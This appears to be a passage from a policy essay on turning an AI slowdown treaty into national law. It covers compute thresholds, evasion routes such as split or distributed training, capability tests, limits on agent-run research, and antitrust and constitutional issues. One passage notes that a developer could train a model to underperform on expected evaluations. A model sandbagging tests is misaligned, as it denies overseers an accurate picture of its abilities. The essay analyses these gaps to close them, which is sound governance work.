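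The draft defines a "training run" as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play (in which a system learns by playing against itself). It counts FLOP as 16-bit equivalents or as the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve its total by switching to faster 8-bit arithmetic.

The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would take around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 chips perform 1.58×10^16 operations per second and reach the threshold in 7.3 days. The drafters get the same figure by assuming 50 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on an H100. They call this realistic but optimistic. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips need about 18 days. Reaching the ban at 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times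 as long, which is two years on the faster assumption and five on the slower. A regulator worried about hidden training should plan for the faster figure, because a determined violator would tune its software well.

The limit on chips therefore works by making a large, secret training run very slow. This protection weakens as methods improve. If developers needed only a third of the compute for the same result a year later, a two-year run would take eight months.

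Lab A's first run would be 80 times the Strict Threshold. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the drafters put near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3×10^24 FLOP to train and would have been illegal. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found other proposals with thresholds for regulation of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest, which reflects how little anyone knows about the scale at which training becomes dangerous.

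### A fixed ceiling or a limit on growth

A fixed ceiling stays the same until somebody changes it, while a limit on growth rises at a set rate. The ceiling in the invented clause, for example, doubles every year. If the largest training runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, they would be 125 times as large as today after three years, but the ceiling would have risen only eightfold.

Including better algorithms changes the comparison. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The last column of the table shows "effective compute" at that rate, meaning the compute that today's methods would need to match the later model.

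| Rule over three years | Growth in the largest run | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, fivefold growth a year | 125 times | 3,375 times |
| Ceiling that doubles every year | 8 times | 216 times |
| Fixed ceiling | None | 27 times |

Without a limit, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year and pass 216 times its starting level shortly before the end of the second year. The doubling ceiling would thus stretch about two years of progress over three. A fixed ceiling would allow about 15 months of progress in those three years. To keep effective compute constant, the parties would have to cut the ceiling by two thirds every year.

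These results depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also co-authored the draft treaty, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, three years under the doubling ceiling would still allow about two and a half years of ordinary progress.

The delay could be longer than this. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that restricting compute may also slow algorithmic progress. But the hypothetical ceiling applies to each model and doesn't limit total research compute, so a company that couldn't run one huge job might use the spare capacity for thousands of small experiments.

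A growth limit could instead be based on each company's largest earlier model. If Lab A's largest had used 2×10^25 FLOP, a rule against more than doubling would allow up to 4×10^25 and rule out its request. A rival that had already reached 5×10^25 could go to 10^26. Such a rule would preserve the leader's advantage and give every company a reason to train a larger model before the treaty took effect. A common ceiling avoids both problems, though companies far below it could keep growing without slowing down until they reached it.

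### How a compute limit loses its grip

Sudden improvements in algorithms are harder for regulators to plan for than steady ones, which give some warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, a gain that would ordinarily have taken about two years.

Splitting work is a more direct way around a limit. A company could divide training into successive runs that each stay below a threshold. It could also spread one run over many small groups of chips, a technique called distributed training. Barnett considers this one of the main ways someone could train a dangerous model without a large monitored data centre. Possible responses include capping the memory of unmonitored groups, which the draft treaty already does, and lowering the cap on their size. The lower the size cap, the more owners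 the authorities would have to find and watch.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The smaller model acquires some of the larger one's abilities with a fraction of the compute, and its training may fall well below the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning also typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A threshold on post-training therefore has to be much lower than one on pretraining, or it will miss most of the changes that companies make to their models.

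Companies can also shift compute from training to use, because a finished model often gives better results if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match it with enough extra compute at the time of use. These numbers are only illustrative, but the rules do have this gap. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP counts only training compute, as did the 10^26 threshold in the US executive order that Trump cancelled.

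Barnett is less worried about this than Ansari, because very heavy use might need large data centres that inspectors would already be watching. But he also notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. A rule on use would have to cover many more places than a rule on training. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or restrict models in use and found that 15 had commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself. This is a serious weakness for a treaty, but less serious for a national authority dealing with Lab A.

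### What tests can measure

A capability trigger applies when a model passes a test, such as carrying out a cyberattack in a simulation. It addresses the danger more directly than a compute trigger does and would catch a small model with unexpectedly strong abilities. But a model must exist before it can be tested, and by then somebody could copy or steal it.

Scholefield and colleagues describe testing as an immature science. Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift results considerably, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. They also discuss Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, since answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon.

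On that argument, a test would be a good trigger for closer examination but poor proof of danger. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Lab A would benefit from a low score, so it might use weak prompts, allow little reasoning time or train the model to do badly on subjects it expected in the test. An authority could reduce this problem by choosing the test and keeping it secret.

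The law must also specify what happens when test results are unclear. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply evidence of safety. An inconclusive test would let the company continue under the first rule but make it wait under the second, so the choice of rule could affect the pace of development more than the passing score does.

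AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that inspectors compare a model before and after post-training and block its deployment if it has improved too much. They could still allow training that made it safer or more useful in approved fields such as medicine. But if the rule allowed a gain of three points per update, ten updates of two points each would add 20 points without breaking it. Comparing every version with the same reference model would prevent this.

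### Limits on automated research

Fear that AI systems will speed up the creation of their successors has led to proposals to limit AI research itself. A cap on AI's share of that research needs a unit of measurement. If agents at Lab A write 90 percent of the code, run 70 percent of the experiments and choose 10 percent of the research questions, the lab would break a 50 percent cap on the first two measures and meet it on the third. Lab A could also lower AI's share by giving people more routine work, without reducing what its agents do.

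Under the AI Frontiers proposal, which doesn't require a percentage, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they were research into stronger AI. They could also limit how long agents work autonomously, monitor the compute a company spends on running models internally, and prevent AI systems from starting training runs or approving new deployments. The last makes the best trigger because it concerns specific events, so nobody has to estimate a share. The software that assigns jobs to chips can record who or what requested a training run.

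Time limits are harder to make effective. If an agent may work for eight hours before a person reviews it, the rule has to define a review, or an employee can approve a hundred agents with one click. A limit on each agent's hours also doesn't restrict how many agents run. A thousand agents could work for one hour each, as many agent-hours as one agent working for nearly six weeks, without any of them nearing the eight-hour limit. A cap on total internal compute would cover this better, although it would also restrict agents doing safety research or accounting.

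The draft treaty goes further and would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, distributed training that would escape monitoring, and better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. A technical body would sort restricted projects into those that may continue under monitoring and those that must stop. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

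Some of this wording is no more precise than "slow". The draft defines a restricted training method as one that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed. It partly makes up for this by letting the technical body interpret the terms. The restriction would still be difficult to enforce, because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, and researchers can discuss an idea without leaving a record.

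Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, tracking of researchers' employment and auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. They call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but think this one is necessary because algorithms would otherwise keep improving under any compute limit. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some such restrictions, but that they would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research, because the rules are aimed at people. A government that wanted only a modest slowdown could reasonably leave researchers alone and accept that better algorithms would offset part of it.

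### Ways to repair a compute trigger

The best answer to splitting is to add up the computation used in related runs. The European Union's AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that a recital, the explanatory text before a law's articles, includes pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in that amount. The cancelled US order did not say whether fine-tuning counted. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to a model's parameters unless a specific exception applies.

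Two gaps remain. The recital covers work done "prior to deployment", so a company might argue that the count restarts at zero for training after release. Frequent updates also make it hard to say when an old model has become a new one. The draft treaty has a similar weakness, since its thresholds apply to individual runs and its definitions include no rule for adding successive runs together.

Distilled models need different treatment. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer must include the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose AI. That is sensible for deciding which models deserve attention, but it could have an odd result if applied to a ceiling. If the original had used 9.5×10^25 FLOP,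 Lab A could not make a small distilled version that took another 10^25, because the total would exceed 10^26.

A safety margin allows for errors in compute estimates and for improvements in algorithms. Lab A's first run would reach the ceiling exactly if it used 25 percent more compute than estimated. Margins for better algorithms have to be much larger. A threshold set at a tenth of the level that worries a government would last about two years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and less than seven months if it improved sixtyfold. Wide margins also cover more harmless models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that thresholds impose sharp cutoffs on risks that mostly vary continuously, so a company may design a model to fall just below the cutoff.

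Capability tests can identify models that are stronger than their training compute suggests. The draft treaty lets its technical body test models trained within the permitted limits and use the results to decide whether to change those limits. This seems better than making tests the only trigger, because a compute threshold can flag runs that need attention before they begin, and tests can then be used to check whether the threshold still makes sense.

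Thresholds then have to be revised quickly enough to keep up with falling compute requirements. Scholefield and colleagues found one proposal to review them at least once a year and another to change them as often as "every couple of months". If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 17 percent in two months and by two thirds in a year. The EU lets the Commission update its threshold without full parliamentary approval, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it. Either country could therefore block a lasting change that hurt its own companies.

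Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues want a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which should rise as the frontier advances. A ceiling meant to hold back capability may need to fall. If one number served both purposes, a routine update could raise the ceiling and weaken the slowdown. A safer rule would let officials tighten a ceiling quickly but require a slower procedure to relax it. Companies would object, with some justification, if a limit changed partway through a 117-day training run.

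### Lab A's first control: the trigger

Suppose Lab A plans to use 3×10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, with 2.4×10^25 for generating the model's attempts at tasks and 6×10^24 for adjusting its parameters. If only the adjustments count, the model's total is 8.6×10^25 FLOP and Lab A may proceed. Counting the attempts as well raises the total to 1.1×10^26, which exceeds the first year's ceiling.

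Under the draft treaty, Lab A's lawyers could argue that producing an attempt does not optimise any parameters. The authority could answer that the definition names reinforcement learning, which cannot happen without attempts. The European Commission's guidelines are clearer because they include synthetic data generation in the compute that contributes to parameter updates, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

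Companies have a fair objection, which is that they discard much of the data they generate and may use the rest for several models. But choosing the best attempts is part of how the model learns, and the discarded ones made that choice possible. If Lab A could leave them out, it could also move more and more of its spending into the uncounted part. Its trigger therefore counts them. The first entry in Lab A's invented list of controls reads:

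- A model's total includes pretraining, all post-training before or after release, and the compute used to generate training data, including discarded attempts. Data used for several models counts in full for each. Serving customers does not count, and neither do tests whose results play no part in training.
- Every later version carries forward the total of the version it came from. A distilled model includes the original's compute for the approval threshold but not for the ceiling.
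- The approval trigger applies when the planned total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and again whenever Lab A plans to add training to a model above that level.
- The ceiling trigger applies when the planned or actual total would exceed the ceiling in force on the day of the work. A warning comes at 90 percent of the ceiling.
- A model below 10^25 FLOP also needs approval if it matches, on the authority's tests, a model that needed approval.
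- An agent's request to start a training run above 10^22 FLOP needs a person's decision, whatever the model's total.

Lab A calculates the total when it reserves chips for a run. Erben and colleagues suggest notifying the authorities at a similar point, when a developer commits resources to pretraining. The first request, for 8×10^25 FLOP, sets off the approval trigger but stays below the warning level of 9×10^25. In the first year, the reinforcement learning sets off both the approval and ceiling triggers. In the second year, when the ceiling is 2×10^26, it sets off only the approval trigger.

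The entry does not limit how much compute Lab A spends running a finished model. To partly make up for this, the capability tests must give the model at least as much reasoning time and as many attempts as Lab A allows in its own work.

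## From treaty to national law to company duty

A treaty is an agreement between governments, so a company that does what the treaty forbids usually breaks no law unless a legislature has made that conduct illegal. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the United States internationally and still have no force in American courts if Congress has not implemented it. Some treaties take effect without legislation, but where legislation is needed, a presidential memorandum cannot replace it. British courts likewise do not enforce a treaty until an Act of Parliament implements it. Even in the Netherlands, where treaties can enter national law automatically, a prosecutor needs a law that defines the offence and sets a penalty, and the invented clause does neither.

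The implementing law has to specify what the company must do, who is responsible for doing it, what the company must report and what happens if it fails to comply. Countries have applied treaties on chemical weapons, the ozone layer and nuclear material to private firms in this way.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Its Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state to pass a law forbidding "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids the state to do. The state must also enact penalties, which may be criminal or administrative, according to the OPCW, which administers the Convention. A model law from the OPCW's preparatory secretariat repeats the Convention's ban almost word for word, beginning "No person shall".

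In the United States, Congress passed an act to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. A presidential order made the State Department the national authority, and the Commerce Department wrote the rules for industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) dates the first of these rules to 30 December 1999, two years and eight months after the Convention took effect. If a slowdown treaty took as long to impose duties on Lab A, and the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, those runs would by then be about seventy times as large as when the treaty took effect.

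Under the Commerce rules, a site that makes, processes or uses more than a set quantity of certain listed chemicals must declare this every year. It must also declare in advance any additional production it plans (Bureau of Industry and Security, *15 CFR Part 713*). Lab A's later request for 3×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would be similar, because it adds to something the authority already knows about. For the most dangerous class of chemicals, a company must give at least 45 days' notice of an import or export (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Part 710*).

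The facility's "owner, operator, or senior management official" must file, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Under the 1998 act, a company that fails to report or refuses an inspection can face a civil fine, and anyone who makes a chemical weapon can go to prison.

Copying a treaty's words into a criminal law can create an offence that is too broad. The American offence is worded to cover the use of almost any toxic chemical for a non-peaceful purpose. Prosecutors brought it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on another woman's mailbox, car door and doorknob and caused a minor burn. In *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because Congress had not clearly meant a weapons law to cover a local assault. The Convention does at least define a chemical weapon, though broadly. If a law put "No company shall fail to slow"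 in front of the invented clause, a court would have no comparable definition to interpret.

### Producers of ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each chemical a country may produce and consume, so a government has to divide the national amount among its firms. The United States did this in Title VI of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990. Section 604 barred any person from producing more of a listed chemical than a set percentage of that person's production in a base year. For most chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the limit began at 85 percent in 1991 and was due to fall to 15 percent in 1997.

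The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned these shares into allowances. A company uses up allowances as it produces or imports a chemical and can sell any it doesn't need. Producers and importers report their quantities to the agency, and section 603 requires a responsible officer to sign each report. Under the EPA's rules, every kilogram beyond a company's allowances is a separate violation, so the possible penalty grows with the size of the breach.

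Lab A's ceiling applies to each model, so there is no national total to divide among companies. If the parties instead capped each country's total training compute, governments would need something like allowances to divide it.

The parties to the Protocol also changed the ozone limits after Congress had legislated. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that the agency had allowed more use of methyl bromide, a fumigant, than the parties had agreed to at a later meeting. A federal appeals court ruled that the parties' later decisions were international commitments, not law that American courts could enforce. Congress had partly prepared for such changes. Section 606 lets the EPA speed up the phase-out, and under section 614 the stricter provision governs if the statute and the Protocol conflict. When the parties moved the deadline for ending most CFC production up to 1996,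 the EPA could adopt the new date by regulation.

A slowdown treaty would probably change its numerical limits more often, as Scher and colleagues expect of their draft. Without a clause like section 606, a lower ceiling would bind the US government immediately, but Lab A could still legally train up to the old one until Congress acted.

### Nuclear plants

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country signs a general agreement with the IAEA. The practical detail is in a facility attachment, a document that the government and the IAEA negotiate for one plant. The attachment divides the plant into areas, lists the points where the operator must measure nuclear material, and sets out the records, reports and routine inspections that the IAEA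 expects there.

The operator must account for its nuclear material and report to its own government, which passes the figures to the IAEA. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 75 rules put these duties on the holder of a plant's licence once the IAEA has selected the plant. The holder must supply design information and accounting reports and admit inspectors. The Commission can amend the licence to carry out the plant's IAEA facility attachment. It can also fine a company that disobeys, or suspend or revoke the licence it needs to operate.

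Data centres differ in their chips, networks and scheduling software, so a separate document for each site may work better than one uniform rule. The document for a Lab A site could list the site's chip clusters and name the system that counts FLOP on each. Negotiating these documents would take time, but few would be needed because frontier training needs few sites.

The nuclear system is also a poor model because the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, accepted safeguards voluntarily. It can exclude sites that matter to national security, and the IAEA has selected very few of the rest for inspection. A slowdown agreement with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China, where companies build most frontier AI.

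### What the current AI laws could carry

Several AI laws already give a public body some authority over developers, but none of those in the table lets an official refuse a training run because it is too large. The entries for SB 813 and AB 1405 describe the proposals as they stood in 2025.

| Law | Status | What it asks for | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026 | Notice of models above 10^25 FLOP, risk assessment and mitigation | The Commission can restrict or recall a model on the market |
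| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in 2025 | A safety framework with the company's own limits on risk | The company must stop if it judges the risk unacceptable |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, effective January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | None |
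| Illinois SB 315 | Approved in 2026 | Similar, with compulsory outside audits | None |
| California SB 813 | Proposed in 2025 | Voluntary certification by private bodies, in return for some protection in lawsuits | Loss of certification |
| California AB 1405 | Proposed in 2025 | Registration of AI auditors with the state | None over developers |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Security assessment and filing for certain public services | Officials can hold up or suspend a public service |
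| China's research ethics measures | In force since December 2023 | Ethics review of sensitive research before it starts | Reviewers can refuse a project |

The American state laws mostly require a company to publish a policy and follow it. If Lab A's published framework promised a pause at a certain level of risk and Lab A carried on, California's attorney general could seek a civil fine under SB 53. But Lab A writes the framework, and SB 53 lets it change the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, can therefore be lawful.

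The counting rule also matters under SB 53. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Lab A's first run, at 8×10^25 FLOP, would fall below the threshold. Reinforcement learning would raise the total to 1.1×10^26 and bring the model under the law, but only if the compute used to generate the model's attempts counts. The statute does not specify whether it does. The law's stricter duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

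CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, traces how stronger provisions disappeared from state bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement. Early versions of the RAISE Act and later drafts of SB 53 called for outside evaluation, but legislators removed it from both before they became law. According to CSIS, the laws that passed were closest to what companies already did. A power to refuse training runs would go well beyond anything these legislatures have accepted.

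The EU's law is stronger at the point of sale. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, so Lab A would often have to report before the training run finished. However, Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would have little power over a model that Lab A used only internally. The Code of Practice comes closer to a gate on development, because a company that signs it agrees to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the company also defines "acceptable", so Lab A would still make the decision itself.

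China's generative AI measures have a similar limit, since they exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public. Its ethics rules apply earlier, requiring a committee to review certain projects before they start. Outside experts must then review some of these projects again, including highly autonomous decision systems for situations that threaten safety or health. The list of projects that need this second review does not mention training compute and was not written to slow AI development. But China already has a procedure for approving or rejecting projects before they start, and adding a FLOP threshold to the list would be a small formal change.

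American officials have already used other powers to restrict what an AI company does with a finished model. In June 2026, according to CSIS, the government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But export law was designed to control who receives a technology, and using it to limit how a company trains models within the United States would likely lead to a lawsuit.

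The state laws may be struck down or overridden before they can be used to implement a treaty. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. A single federal law would be a better way to implement a treaty than fifty state laws, but the administration wants that law to regulate lightly.

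A law also has to apply to what companies do abroad, because Lab A can rent chips in another country. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to apply their criminal law to their own citizens anywhere, but that provision covers only individuals, not companies. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, suggested that the bill cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. They wanted Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could and act directly only in emergencies. That arrangement would work for a slowdown only if each country trusted the others' regulators to say no to their own companies. The bill has not appeared, and the UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 did not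 list one.

### If companies slow down without a law

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including bare agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means the court will not hear a justification.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this distinction to a scheme in which companies stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. A company that stops on its own has made no agreement and faces little legal risk. If several companies sign a contract to stop whenever one of them fails, they risk a court treating the agreement as illegal per se. They could instead make separate contracts with the same auditor, who would tell all of them to stop. One company's failure would still restrict the others' output,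 but a court might apply the rule of reason because the auditor is independent and the tests are objective. A company that pauses because a law requires it does not violate antitrust law.

Encouragement from officials does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their arrangement to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that tacit approval by government employees gave them no immunity. A pact to slow AI development that companies signed at the White House would also lack immunity unless Congress had authorised it. Companies may, however, lobby together for a law that slows them all, because the Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint petitions to government.

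Six days after Amodei's September essay, four consumers filed an antitrust suit in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges an agreement to improve competing products more slowly and relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies understood the risk, and Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. They do not claim that the safety concerns are false.

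Similar public statements by several executives do not prove an agreement. The plaintiffs' better evidence may be a statement by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Its value depends on what the companies were working on. Sharing test methods is probably lawful, but agreeing on the date of the next large training run may well not be.

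Companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials have shown little enthusiasm. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a specific concern. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

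The proposals for a safe harbour, a defined kind of conduct that the law protects, differ mainly in whether they would cover a slowdown:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already subjects joint research to the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that have a narrow safety trigger, a time limit and a transparent process open to review.
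- The Law Reform Institute has drafted an exemption modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. It would protect the exchange of information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. It would not clearly protect a promise to train less.
- The antitrust agencies could restore their guidelines of 2000, which they withdrew in December 2024. These generally protected groups with no more than 20 percent of a market. The ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants that limit back, with a 25 percent limit for joint research. The leading AI companies together would almost certainly exceed both.
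- The Justice Department can review a specific plan in advance and tell the companies whether it intends to challenge it.

Another weakness of guidance and review letters is that they do not bind private plaintiffs, such as the consumers who brought the *Buist* case. Even if a law orders each company to slow down, Lab A should send its training plans only to the national authority, which should keep them from Lab A's competitors.

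### Constitutional limits on restricting research

An American company that wanted to overturn a limit on training would probably invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A company could argue that training a model is a way of writing it, so requiring a permit to train amounts to requiring a permit to speak.

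The government would reply that a ceiling limits an operation on chips, regardless of the model's subject matter or what anyone publishes. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may regulate conduct that includes some expression if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing that expression and restricts no more expression than it needs to. A court might also decide that a training run is not expression. Either way, a FLOP ceiling seems easier to defend than a rule about what a model may output.

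Restrictions on research methods are more vulnerable in court. Scher and colleagues' draft would prohibit some work on better training algorithms, and a law that stopped a researcher from publishing such a method would restrict an idea because of its content. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a judge granted the government's request to block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case months later, after others had published similar material. The case suggests that a court might accept a narrow restriction to prevent a grave danger, but that the restriction might not keep the information from spreading.

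The milder laws could also raise a free speech problem, because they compel companies to publish. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A report on whether a model helps someone build a chemical weapon is more factual, so the ruling may not extend to it.

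The Constitution also requires a law that imposes penalties to give fair notice of what it forbids. A fine for failing to "slow" would be easy to challenge as too vague. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is clear, provided the law defines how to count operations. A company might also claim that a rule that idles its chips is a taking of its property, for which the government must pay. That claim looks weak as long as Lab A can still use the chips to serve customers or train smaller models.

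### Whether detailed duties protect the largest companies

Ferguson's remark about moats resembles the criticism that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic and other incumbents. Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and compliance staff, and they often help write the rules.

The usual reply, that the laws apply only to the largest developers, holds only if the threshold is high enough. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Lab A's first run on 20,000 chips for 117 days would cost about $112 million, more than a small start-up spends on one model. But a run at the approval threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cost only $14 million. If approval required a staff of 20 at $300,000 each, the $6 million expense would be about 5 percent of the cost of Lab A's run and over 40 percent of the cost of a run at the threshold. The objection therefore has some force for companies just above the threshold.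 The authority could address it by requiring a short form for runs far below the ceiling and a full review for those close to it.

How a law allocates permits can affect who profits from it. When the EPA introduced CFC allowances in the 1980s, it gave them free to existing producers and importers based on their past business. Those companies stood to gain as supply shrank and prices rose, so Congress taxed the chemicals to take back part of the windfall. A national cap on training compute would create the same problem if the government allocated shares by past use. It could auction the shares instead, but the richest companies might buy most of them. Setting the same compute limit for every model would avoid the need to allocate shares.

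### Lab A's second control: the legal duty

The second entry in Lab A's invented list is the duty that the implementing law places on it:

- Lab A must not, itself or through any affiliate or supplier in any country, start, continue or add to a training run that meets the approval trigger without the national authority's written permission, or take any model's total above the ceiling in force that day.

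"Continue" covers a run that Lab A began lawfully but that then used more compute than planned, and "add to" covers the reinforcement learning. The reference to suppliers prevents Lab A from moving the work to rented chips abroad and arguing that somebody else did the training. The authority cannot permit training above the ceiling, so in the first year it can approve Lab A's first run but not the reinforcement learning.

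The law should also contain the rule for counting FLOP. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), American courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. If the law left "training" undefined, Lab A could ask a judge to exclude the compute that generates the model's attempts, which would bring the second run back under the ceiling. Congress can still let the agency set the yearly ceiling if it grants that power explicitly.

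## Named owners inside the company

A duty on Lab A has no effect until particular people know that it is theirs. Every control involves four roles, and the count of training compute is a good example:

- The operator runs the control. At Lab A this is the engineer who maintains the software that adds up each model's FLOP.
- The owner answers for it. If the total is wrong, the owner has to explain why, even if somebody else made the mistake.
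- The checker tests whether the control works, for instance by recalculating the total from the chip logs.
- The board of directors, usually through a committee, oversees the other three and can have them replaced.

A small company can let one person be both operator and owner, but the owner should never also be the checker, because they would be checking their own work. Banks have long divided responsibility similarly, and the White House accord's layers, which end with a board committee, follow the same pattern.

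### Duties that nobody in particular holds

Suppose the national authority finds that Lab A reported 8×10^25 FLOP for a model that took 1.1×10^26 to train, and asks why. The head of research says the infrastructure department does the counting. The infrastructure department says it counted the compute that research had labelled as training. The lawyers say they filed the number they received. All three answers may be true. The authority can fine Lab A, but it still does not know who could have prevented the error, and none of these people had expected to be asked.

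After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported in 2013 that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

Assigning a duty to "the safety team" is only slightly better, because a company can reorganise a team whenever it likes. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had the previous month disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If a law had given that team a control to run, the authority would have had to settle whether the team still existed before asking about the control.

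Companies have reason to name legal entities in their compliance documents, since the law usually places its duties on those entities. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the EU Code of Practice. A legal entity can pay a large fine and cannot resign, but it cannot answer an inspector's questions, so the law should bind both the company and a named person.

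### Who decides at four developers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve policies and finds some form of accountability in all of them. Only eight set conditions for halting development, so the other four have somebody to oversee the policy but no rule that would require that person to stop the work.

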